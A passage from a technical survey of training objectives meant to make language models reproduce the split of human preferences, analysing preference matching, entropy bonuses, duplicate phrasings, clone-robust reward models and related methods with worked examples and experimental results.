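which has the required form only if β = 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF is not preference matching. They treat the even reference as a special case that might be useful when there are few possible answers.

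A developer could also drop the regularizer and change the payoff that the policy competes for. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats training as a game between two policies, where the payoff is some function of the preference share. If the payoff is the share itself, the winning policy always answers A when the vote is 60–40 in A's favor. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff that a developer could learn from data guarantees a unique equilibrium at the matching policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes perfectly.

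### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Reward plus entropy is an old objective in robotics and control. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained robots to "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". The training maximizes reward plus α times entropy, summed over the steps of a task. The randomness helps a robot explore and makes it less sensitive to errors in its model of the world. There is no population of voters, so the robot's behaviour has no split to match.

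The two methods are more alike in their mathematics than in their purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) sets α to 1 and shows that, if actions have predictable effects, the best policy produces each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When outcomes are partly random, the same calculation yields policies that take excessive risks. This problem doesn't arise when a language model answers a single prompt, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

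The main difference is how one chooses α. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that one can always absorb α into the reward by dividing every reward by it. A coefficient of 1 therefore has no meaning until the unit of reward is fixed. In robotics, the designer decides how many points a metre of walking is worth, so α has to be tuned. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust it automatically until the policy's average entropy reaches a chosen target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the exponential in Levine's framework as a modelling assumption chosen because it gives the desired result.

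In RLHF, the votes set the scale of the reward. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer should win 73% of comparisons between the two, and developers can check whether it does. If the votes instead follow σ(s · (r(A) − r(B))) for some scale s, the matching coefficient is 1/s. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for tasks with many steps, where learning from comparisons and entropy-regularized training lead to the same policy at one particular entropy coefficient.

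An entropy bonus therefore matches preferences only if its coefficient is the right size. Slocum and colleagues also find that a coefficient of 1 gives proportional output, and they note that the bonuses in ordinary reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they consider. Without another penalty, a bonus that small would remove B, just as a small β does.

Xiao and colleagues present their objective as needing no tuning, unlike the maximum-entropy objective. In their experiments, however, they divide the learned reward by a parameter β, trying values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, to correct for a reward model with the wrong scale. This correction is reasonable, but it amounts to tuning the entropy coefficient.

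### Link functions other than the exponential

The logarithm in the regularizer comes from the exponential in Plackett–Luce. Xiao and colleagues extend the derivation to populations that choose an answer with probability proportional to g(r), where g is some positive, increasing function. Their Theorem 3 gives the regularizer as

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + C₁ + ( G(g⁻¹(π)) + C₂ ) / π,

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and G is its integral. When g is the exponential, this reduces to the earlier formula.

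For other functions, the theorem is wrong as stated. Its proof writes each reward as g⁻¹(π_i) plus a constant. But if S is the sum of g(r) over all answers, the reward is g⁻¹(S · π_i), and S separates out as an added constant only when g is exponential. Suppose g(r) = r and the rewards are 3 and 2, which again mean a 60–40 vote. The formula gives R(π) = −π/2, and the objective becomes 1.5 + 2q − q², where q is the probability of A. This is highest at q = 1, so A gets all the probability. The formula works if S equals 1, as it does with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4.

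An easy fix is to replace each reward r with log g(r) and keep the ordinary entropy bonus, because choosing in proportion to g(r) is the same as choosing in proportion to exp(log g(r)). In the example, the new rewards differ by log 3 − log 2 = 0.405, and the policy returns to 60–40. These models therefore describe the same patterns of choice as Plackett–Luce and differ only in the scale on which they express rewards.

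Another way to generalize is to make the vote share a different function F of the reward gap, as Halpern and colleagues do in their survey. If F is the cumulative normal distribution, the same vote gives a smaller reward gap, and an entropy bonus with coefficient 1 would turn a 60–40 vote into a 56–44 policy and a 90–10 vote into a 78–22 policy.

Economists have studied which regularizer fits which pattern of choice in order to describe consumers. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) models random choice as maximizing expected utility plus a nonlinear term. When that term is entropy, as *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) notes, the result is the multinomial logit model, which has the same formula as Plackett–Luce. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) reports a broader theorem by Hofbauer and Sandholm. If people's utilities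 vary continuously, a single imaginary agent who maximizes average utility but also likes variety can reproduce the population's choices.

A suitable regularizer therefore exists for the normal distribution too. With more than two answers, though, it may not split into a separate term for each answer. −log π is convenient because it does split this way. Xiao and colleagues leave open which function best describes people's preferences.

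### Wrong scale, limited networks and imperfect training

Multiplying every reward by ten changes a matching policy, because the policy reproduces the shares that the rewards imply, but it does not change a policy that maximizes reward alone. With the entropy bonus, the reward model therefore has to get the size of every gap between rewards right.

The proof also assumes that the network can represent any distribution. If it cannot, training minimizes KL(π ‖ π*) over the policies the network can represent. Haarnoja and colleagues use the same divergence to fit their restricted policies. Suppose a network must give the same answer probabilities for two prompts, one with a 60–40 vote for A and the other with a 90–10 vote for A. The average share for A is 75%, but the best common policy gives A 79% of the time because the objective averages the reward gaps, not the shares. The errors are worse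 when the possible answers include all text, and Xiao and colleagues had to modify the objective before it produced natural language.

The analysis also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. In the table for the 60–40 vote, the total is 0.916 at the optimum, 0.896 when A gets 50% and 0.895 when A gets 70%. A training run that comes within about 0.02 of the best score could therefore end anywhere between an even split and 70–30. That range is still far from collapse, since a policy that always gives A scores 0.51 below the optimum.

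### Matching the reward model but not the population

Even if all these assumptions hold, the policy matches the population only if the population chooses as Plackett–Luce says it does. In the three-answer example, the fitted rewards were about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. Their exponentials are 1, 1.70 and 0.37, which lead to this policy:

| Answer | First-choice share | Matching policy |
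|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 33% |
| B | 45% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 12% |

The policy exactly satisfies the definition of preference matching, yet it gives A, the majority's first choice, only a third of the time. One user in eight gets C, which everyone ranks below B. If people had compared only A and B, the matching policy would have given A 55% of the time and B 45%, so including C in the comparisons lowers A's share by 22 percentage points.

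The policy does preserve the Borda scores, since it splits probability between any two answers as the fitted rewards imply. Standard training at β = 0.1 with an even reference would nearly eliminate A, and the entropy bonus prevents this. But the bonus cannot recover information about first choices that was lost when the rewards were fitted.

If each voter instead picked one favourite from all three answers, the fitted rewards would put A about 0.2 above B and push C's reward down without limit. The same entropy bonus would then produce a policy very close to the voters' 55–45–0 split of first choices.

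## Matching preferences over whole texts instead of a few options

The entropy bonus reproduces a 60–40 vote exactly when there are only two possible answers. But a language model can word the same answer in many ways, and the matching formula gives each wording its own probability.

Suppose 60% of people hold view A, 40% hold view B, and nobody cares about wording. The model can phrase A in three ways and B in one. Each phrasing of A beats B 60–40, and any two phrasings of A tie. The Bradley–Terry model fits all six pairs perfectly, giving each phrasing of A a reward 0.405 higher than B's. If B's reward is 0, the exponentials of the four rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The preference-matching policy therefore expresses view A with probability 4.5/5.5, or 82%, although only 60% of people hold it.

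If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of phrasings and p is A's preference share, view A gets

n(A) · p / ( n(A) · p + n(B) · (1 − p) ).

| Phrasings of A | Phrasings of B | Probability of view A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 82% |
| 10 | 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 4% |

The last row describes a plausible case. A text with ten places where two words would do equally well has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and a text with five such places has 32. Matching over texts can therefore nearly eliminate the majority's view just because B takes longer to explain than A.

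The entropy bonus causes this. The entropy of a policy over texts equals its entropy over views plus the average entropy of the wording within each view, so a view with n equally good phrasings can receive an extra log n. For three phrasings, that is 1.10, the same as the reward gap implied by a 75–25 vote.

### Red buses and blue buses

Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gérard Debreu objected to it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined someone who chooses a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. Suppose this listener is also offered a second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, and likes it just as much as the first. Luce's assumption implies that they would now choose Debussy only 3/7 of the time, or 43%, and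 so would choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

McFadden made the same point about commuters. If two thirds of them drive and one third take the bus, adding a second bus line identical to the first shouldn't change the share who drive, but the formula predicts that it will fall to half. Economists usually use a red bus and a blue bus in this example. McFadden's derivation gives each option an independent random term for personal taste, but someone who dislikes red buses probably dislikes blue ones too. He advised using the formula only where people see the options as distinct.

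Different phrasings of one view are not distinct in this sense. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model guessing someone's favourite pet with the word "dog", "cat" or "feline". If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, the formula gives each word a third of the probability, so cats get two thirds. Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences over text violate the axiom, because almost any message has near-equivalents.

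They also say the flaw does little harm in the usual procedure, where developers fit rewards to pairs and then maximize them. In the opening example, the fitted rewards correctly rank every phrasing of A above B, which is enough for maximizing reward. The flaw matters more for preference matching, which uses the formula to set the probability of every text.

The usual procedure also becomes less reliable when people choose from longer lists. Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", to which GPT-3.5 tends to give a brief answer and GPT-4 a fuller one. When the list had one answer from each model and a large majority preferred GPT-4's, the learned rewards ranked GPT-4's answers higher. When it had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the rewards could rank GPT-3.5's answers higher even though a large majority still preferred GPT-4's. If 70% of people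 want the fuller answer and divide evenly among three versions of it, each version gets about 23% of the choices, while the brief answer gets 30%.

Duplicates therefore hurt a view when people pick from a list and help it when a matching policy samples from all texts. The two effects can cancel. If people in the opening example chose among all four texts, each of the three phrasings of A would get 20% and B would get 40%, so a policy matching those shares would express A 60% of the time. But the effects cancel only for the texts people saw. If the model can also produce three more phrasings of A with the same reward, the policy would express A 75% of the time.

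### Near-duplicates among the candidates

Pairwise votes have their own duplication problem, because an answer's Borda score depends on the other candidates. B ranked first in the three-answer example, but if the candidates include nine interchangeable versions of A, A's Borda score is 0.51 and B's is 0.505, so A ranks first. Adding an option that isn't a duplicate can also change the result. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a policy trained on votes about red and blue almost always gave blue, the majority's choice. When green was added as a third option, the policy almost always gave red.

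Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones, and since the 1980s they have asked that adding a clone should not change who wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this condition to reward models. Their version requires that when a near-copy of a candidate is added, it gets almost the same reward as the original, and the rewards of all existing candidates barely change. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model, with a penalty on large rewards, does not meet this condition.

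To address this, they weight the comparisons. They represent each text as a point in space using an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. A text's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in the loss in proportion to the product of its two texts' weights.

Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which the space is a square and candidates at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy is added a tenth of a side from the third candidate, the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight drops to 0.025, while the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to such copies if people's rewards vary smoothly across the space.

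They tried both fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model scored romance highest on the original data and art highest after the researchers added clones. The weighted model's scores barely changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test used only one prompt and simulated voters, so it does not show how common the problem is. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding and distance, so a developer still has to decide when two responses count as close.

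Robust rewards alone do not solve the counting problem. Weighting changes nothing in the opening example, where the rewards already fit every pair. A new phrasing of A should get nearly the same reward as the old ones, so a matching policy gives it nearly the same probability as each of them, and A's total goes up. The weights would have to enter the policy as well:

π(y) = w(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z.

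If A's three phrasings share a weight of one half and B has the other half, this policy expresses A 60% of the time.

### Nonsense and length

Most strings a model could write express no view. OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,272. If 100 of those tokens would continue the text sensibly at every step, only about one in 10²⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens would make sense. For a matching policy to write sensible text even half the time, the reward model would have to score nonsense about 622 points lower than sensible text. The unanimous votes in the earlier examples produced gaps of only four to six points, and annotators rarely vote on random strings.

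Xiao and colleagues had this problem when they trained OPT-1.3B with the unmodified entropy bonus. They measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to a text's tokens. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On 12,500 test samples, perplexity was 7.24 with the standard KL penalty and 2,343.56 with pure preference matching.

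With Llama-2-7B, the difference was only 7.15 against 5.48, but some of the matched model's answers were still unusable. One just repeated the word "thank". Endless repetition is unexpected at the optimum of an objective that rewards randomness, so the training had probably gone wrong in some other way too.

The bonus also favours long answers. A text's bonus, −log π(y), is the sum of −log of its token probabilities. No term is negative, so each further token can increase the bonus but never reduce it.

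Xiao and colleagues found that their reference models usually gave one of two random answers nearly all the relative probability. They suspected that differences in length explain this, but answers of equal length would show much the same pattern. If the log probabilities of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the log probabilities of two 100-token answers typically differ by about 14. Roughly three quarters of pairs would then be more lopsided than 99–1, even if the reference model didn't lean towards either view.

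### Matching only among plausible texts

To keep the model writing natural language, Xiao and colleagues divide the possible answers to a prompt x into a set M(x) of meaningful texts and everything else. A policy should match preferences inside M(x) and give nothing outside it. A constraint for every meaningless string would be unworkable, so they relax the problem. The quantity to maximize is the policy's average of

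- r(y) − log π(y), if y is in M(x);
- r(y) − log( π(y)/ε ), if it is not,

where ε is a small positive number.

Since −log(π(y)/ε) equals −log π(y) + log ε, the second line is the ordinary entropy bonus with the reward of every meaningless text lowered by log(1/ε). By the earlier result, the optimal policy gives each text y in M(x) probability exp(r(y))/Z and each text outside it probability ε · exp(r(y))/Z. Among the texts in M(x), the policy is exactly preference matching, which is the paper's Theorem 4. As ε approaches zero, so does the probability of the texts outside M(x).

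The theorem holds for any choice of M(x), including a bad one. If M(x) contained phrasings of A but none of B, a policy that never expressed B would satisfy the theorem. Within M(x), a view with more phrasings still gets more probability.

In practice, a text counts as plausible, and so belongs to M(x), if its probability under the reference model, π_ref(y | x), is at least some threshold α. Xiao and colleagues also replace the constant ε with π_ref(y | x), which is tiny for nonsense. In the 100-token example, a constant ε would have to be around 10⁻²⁷⁰. For texts below the threshold, the objective is then the same as the usual KL penalty with β = 1, so the method combines matching with standard training.

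They test thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which would be too high if applied to the probabilities of whole texts. At most ten texts can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a 100-token answer with an average token probability of one fifth has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. M(x) would therefore be empty for nearly every prompt, and the method would reduce to standard training. The results differ from standard training, so the software presumably applied the threshold token by token. Theorem 4 is about whole texts and does not cover that version.

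### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset of human preferences with 112,000 training examples. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning with PPO. Each reward model had the same architecture as the model it trained. Both the standard and the conditional method divided rewards by β, which was set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.

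Their main measure is the preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they take two generated answers and compute the trained model's relative probability for the first, π(y₁)/(π(y₁) + π(y₂)). They use the KL divergence to compare this with the preference share that the reward model implies, then average over prompts. A value of zero would be a perfect match.

| Training | Divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
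|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, α = 0.3 | 0.71 | 256 | 7.33 | 1.64 |
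| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1, α = 0.1 | 0.80 | 257 | 7.82 | 1.51 |

The paper's headline reductions in divergence are from 2.23 to 1.57 (about 29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (about 41%) for OPT-1.3B, but they come from different values of β. With β = 0.1, the best result for Llama-2-7B is a reduction from 1.53 to 1.33 (13%). With β = 1, the value required by the theory, the best result for OPT-1.3B is a reduction from 1.17 to 0.89 (24%). Still, the conditional method had a lower divergence than standard training in all 18 combinations of model, β and α.

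Both models are still far from matching the reward model's preferences. A model that puts all its probability on one answer when the reward model gives that answer 21% has a divergence of about 1.57. A model that gave the two texts in every pair equal probability would have a lower divergence than that, unless the reward model's preferences were typically more lopsided than 99–1.

The matched models also wrote much longer answers. Llama-2-7B went from 108 tokens under standard training to 254 at α = 0.3, and several other settings ended at 256 or 257, which looks like a cap on length. A token-level threshold would explain this. Suppose the reference model gives one next token a probability of 0.6, another 0.2, and splits the remaining 0.2 among many rare ones. Under the KL penalty, these probabilities are the tokens' weights and add up to 1, so longer texts aren't favored just because there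 are more of them. At α = 0.3, the most likely token's weight rises to 1, which brings the total to 1.4. At α = 0.1, two tokens have a weight of 1 and the total is 2.2. The combined weight of all texts therefore grows with each added token. It grows fastest at the lowest threshold, where the answers were also longest.

The entropy bonus also did not raise the reported entropy. For Llama-2-7B at α = 0.3 and β = 1, entropy was 1.05 for the standard model and 0.79 for the matched one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate the model on responses above the threshold. These figures are probably averages per token, since a whole-text entropy of 1.05 would mean that the model had only about three answers to each prompt. Multiplying them by response length gives about 113 for the standard model and 201 for the matched one. The matched model's larger bonus would then come from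 its longer responses, since its entropy per token was lower.

Length may account for part of the improvement in the main measure. If each model was scored on its own answers, and nearly all of the matched model's answers reached the length cap, the answers in each of its pairs were almost equal in length. That would make their relative probabilities less extreme, whatever the model had learned about preferences. Comparing the models on pairs of fixed length would settle this.

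The measure has a deeper limitation, since it compares strings and not views. In the opening example, the policy that expresses A 82% of the time has a divergence of zero. A policy that expresses A 60% of the time, with 20% on each phrasing, gives each phrasing of A half the probability of B's only phrasing. The measure would expect it to have one and a half times as much, and charges the policy 0.145 for every such pair. It therefore prefers the policy that misrepresents the population. (Surveys allow a comparison of views themselves, but they bring other difficulties.)

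OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B were small models even when the paper came out in 2024, and Xiao and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more. The tables give a single figure per setting, without the spread across repeated runs, and the researchers call their test of naturalness "somewhat arbitrary". Nobody seems to have published an independent replication on these models or larger ones.

### Keeping the reference model as a guide to phrasing

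Xiao and colleagues regard the reference model's influence as a bias, but it also solves the counting problem. Let π_ref(A) stand for the total probability of all texts that express view A. If votes depend only on the view, the optimum under the KL penalty with β = 1 satisfies

π*(A) / π*(B) = ( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) · p / (1 − p).

If the reference model expresses each view half the time, the trained policy expresses A 60% of the time, no matter how many phrasings A has. Nonsense stays rare because it was rare in the reference model, and longer answers get no advantage from being more numerous. The reference model's own leaning between the views still affects the result.

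A reference model thus contains both a habit of phrasing worth keeping and a split between views that the votes ought to replace. One could separate them by subtracting log π_ref(v) from the reward of every text that expresses view v, then training with the ordinary penalty at β = 1. If the reference model favors A 90–10, this raises the reward of B's texts by log 9, or about 2.2, relative to A's, and the optimal split is 60–40. This method resembles the nested models that economists developed after the bus example, in which a commuter first chooses between car and bus and then between buses.

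The correction requires an estimate of π_ref(v) for each prompt. A developer could sample 200 answers from the reference model and have a classifier sort them by view. A view with a 10% share would appear about 20 times, give or take four, which is accurate enough for the correction. But a view that the reference model expresses once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear at all. Minority views are the most likely to be that rare.

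Someone must also decide which texts express the same view. Procaccia and colleagues suggest clustering texts by common features before fitting the rewards, partly because each generated text usually appears in only one comparison. But clusters can still split one view into several. "Raise the minimum wage" and "raise the minimum wage gradually" might be one position or two. If a developer counts them as two, and each beats the opposing view 60–40, matching gives the pair a combined probability of 75%.

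## Other training objectives that aim at proportional output

Preference matching removes the reference model from the target, which is why wording caused so many problems. Other methods aim at different distributions. Some keep part of the reference model's influence, some give every good answer equal weight, and some take the 60% directly from a survey or divide it among several reward models. They are easiest to compare by what each would do with the 60–40 vote if training worked perfectly.

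### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning. It gives the two parts of the KL penalty, entropy and the pull towards the reference model, separate coefficients, so training maximizes

average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) · log π_ref(y) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Setting α = β gives the standard objective, and α = 1 with β = 0 gives preference matching.

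The optimum follows as it did for the KL penalty. Collecting everything under one sum gives

α · Σ π(y) · log( π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / π(y) ),

which is highest when

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z.

With two answers, the policy's odds are therefore the reference odds to the power β/α, times the vote odds to the power 1/α. For the 60–40 vote and β = 0.1, the probability of A is:

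| α | α/β | Reference 10–90 | Reference 50–50 | Reference 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 72% | 88% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 61% | 73% | 83% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 60% | 65% |

Slocum and colleagues say that α = 1 recovers proportional representation. This is exactly true only when the reference model is even, but the values in the last row stay within about five points of 60%. Standard training at β = 1 lands much further away when the reference model is uneven. For many answers, they say that output follows the share of people who rank each answer first. This holds only if the votes fit the Plackett–Luce model, and they don't in the three-answer example.

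As with DPO, one can solve the optimum for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( α · log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − β · log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) )

This trains the policy directly on recorded votes. It also inherits DPO's problem with unanimous records, whatever the value of α.

### A temperature for whole texts

Raising the standard optimum at the same β to the power β/α, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, also gives this optimum. Raising probabilities to the power 1/t is called sampling at temperature t, and developers normally do it one token at a time. Soft Preference Learning in effect applies the temperature α/β to whole texts, which gives different results.

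Suppose a model starts with X 60% of the time and continues with P (70%) or Q (30%). Otherwise it starts with Y and always continues with R.

| Text | Original | Token temperature 2 | Whole-text temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| XQ | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| YR | 40% | 45% | 37% |

Token-by-token scaling makes YR the most probable text, although XP was more probable before. Scaling whole texts never changes their order of probability, so the majority's preferred text stays the most probable.

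A high temperature still flattens differences that should remain. In the earlier case with three phrasings of view A and one of view B, if the reference model splits its answers evenly between the views, the ideal policy with α = 1 and β = 0.1 expresses A 80% of the time, almost as often as under preference matching (82%).

A bigger problem is that this target can favor nonsense. Suppose the reference model gives each of 100 sensible next tokens a probability of about 1%, and each of 50,000 senseless ones a probability of one in a billion. Raising these probabilities to the power 0.1 gives weights of 0.63 and 0.13, so the senseless tokens together outweigh the sensible ones by about 100 to 1. Unless the reward model gives nonsense very low rewards, a policy that reached this target would be unusable. Real training goes better, presumably because the loss compares only recorded texts and does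 little to raise the probability of random strings.

### The Mistral-7B experiments

Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept β at 0.1, varied α, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts. They measured quality by win rate against GPT-4 on a chatbot benchmark, a separate reward model's score, and cross-entropy with the reference model. They measured diversity by the distance between the answers' embeddings and by a language model's ratings of how much the answers differed in logic and content.

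Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. In six of them, it also beat DPO combined with filters that discard improbable tokens. Its quality declined at high α, but its output never became mostly nonsensical, whereas DPO's did at token temperatures above about 1.5.

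The second experiment gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. DPO was the best method on easy and medium problems. With 128 attempts at the hard problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised token temperature by 4%. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

Variety helps when a model can make many attempts at a problem, because the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Raising p from 0.1% to 0.5% on a hard problem lifts the chance of success in 128 attempts from 12% to 47%. Lowering p from 60% to 50% on an easy problem makes almost no difference.

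The third experiment tested calibration on the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and MMLU. A model is well calibrated if answers it gives 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. DPO made calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning, but raising α/β soon made it better than that baseline, at similar accuracy.

These experiments are good evidence that the method preserves useful variety. They provide much less evidence about representation, because calibration on factual questions concerns correct answers, and none of the three tests compares the model's output with the vote shares of a divided population.

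Slocum and colleagues report the best performance somewhere between standard training and full proportionality (α = 1). With β = 0.1, full proportionality corresponds to α/β = 10, and the chat experiment tried ratios of 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. The researchers suggest that some of the disagreement in the data is noise, so giving the majority extra weight filters out errors, as a majority vote does. The flattening of the reference model could also explain the result, because at α/β = 10 the reference model does little to keep the text fluent. The experiments varied both effects together and so can't separate them.

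### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks come from work on generating structured objects such as graphs, where researchers want many good candidates instead of one. Each finished object y has a positive reward R(y), and the network learns to produce it with probability R(y)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all finished objects. The name comes from picturing probability as flowing from an empty start through partial objects to finished ones. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) used the method to train a language model to sample unobserved text that links an input to an output.

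A common training loss is

( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²,

where Z is a number that the network also learns. The loss is zero for every text only if π(y) = R(y)/Z. Unlike reward maximization, this never favours putting all the probability on the best answer.

Proportionality to reward is not yet proportionality to preference, however. For the policy's odds to equal the vote's odds, R(A)/R(B) must equal exp(r(A) − r(B)) for every pair, where r is the Bradley–Terry score. So R must be the exponential of the score, up to a constant factor. If a developer used the score itself, the result would depend on where its scale happens to start, which Bradley–Terry leaves open:

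| Reward used for the 60–40 vote | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, with B at 0 | 0.405 | 0 | 100% |
| Score, with B at 1 | 1.405 | 1 | 58% |
| Score, with B at 10 | 10.405 | 10 | 51% |
| Exponential of the score | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |

Setting B's reward to 0.81 would give A 60%, but with B at the same value, a 90–10 vote would become a 79–21 split. If outputs are instead sampled in proportion to the exponential of the reward, the target is the preference-matching policy, which has the same problem with multiple phrasings.

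Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the method to training on mathematics and programming tasks. They describe it as matching the full reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. But they also multiply by the reference model's probability, so the target is

π_ref(y) · exp(15 · r(y)) / Z.

This target has the same form as the optimum under the ordinary KL penalty, with β = 1/15, or about 0.067. For the 60–40 vote and an even reference model, it gives A 99.8% of the time. FlowRL also divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length. At zero loss, this makes the exponent grow with the number of tokens, so the target is even sharper.

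Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL beat GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks and produced more varied solutions. Sinha and colleagues compared FlowRL with GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has many valid answers and the score is the share of them that a model finds. FlowRL scored lower than GRPO on two of three tasks. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but nothing in the formula suggests that FlowRL's ideal policy should be more varied than that of KL-penalized training.

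### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose a simpler route to reward-proportional output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a frequent answer contributes to more updates than a rare one with the same reward. Inverse probability scaling divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which cancels this advantage. If z_i is the number (logit) from which the policy computes the probability π_i, idealized training changes it at the rate

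r_i − π_i · Σ r_k.

The change stops when π_i = r_i / Σ r_k. The change also equals the slope of Σ r_i · log π_i, so the method is equivalent to supervised training on data in which each answer appears in proportion to its reward. Rewards therefore can't be negative, and to match a vote, the reward must again be the exponential of the Bradley–Terry score.

In practice, the software estimates π_i by counting answers within a GRPO group. Suppose a group of ten contains six As, each with a reward of 1.5, and four Bs, each with a reward of 1. Dividing each reward by its answer's share of the group gives 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 for A and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for B, so the update favours neither. With seven As and three Bs, the scores are 2.1 for A and 3.3 for B, and training moves the policy back towards B. GRPO's division by the standard deviation otherwise erases the vote margin, but it is harmless here because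 it does not change which answer scores higher.

Counting answers also avoids the problem of multiple phrasings. In a small test with two equally rewarded outcomes, one could be reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO produced almost only the outcome with 35 paths, while inverse probability scaling kept both at similar frequencies. If the outcomes were views and the paths were phrasings, a view would not become more frequent under inverse probability scaling just because it had more phrasings.

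On HypoSpace, the method found far more of the valid answers than either alternative:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| 3D reconstruction | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

The main weakness is that the method depends on counting answers. Two essays almost never match word for word, so someone has to sort answers to open-ended questions by view before counting them. Small minorities are also hard to count. If the policy answers B 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no B, and a group of only As has no differing answers to compare.

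Sinha and colleagues set a floor ε on the estimated probability to prevent extreme scores. On the causal task, their best setting was a group of 16 with ε = 0.2. That floor would eliminate the minority in a 90–10 vote because, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, an A always scores at least 0.9, while a B scores at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. A setting that works well for finding many equally valid answers can therefore represent people poorly.

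### Equal weight for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a flat distribution over good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty but changes the rewards. The developer picks a threshold τ. Answers that score below it keep their rewards. Every answer y at or above it gets

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

where z, the anchor, is the good answer in the batch to which the reference model gives the highest probability. Putting this into the formula for the KL optimum cancels π_ref(y), which leaves π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β) / Z for every good answer. All of them therefore become equally probable, however rare some were in the reference model.

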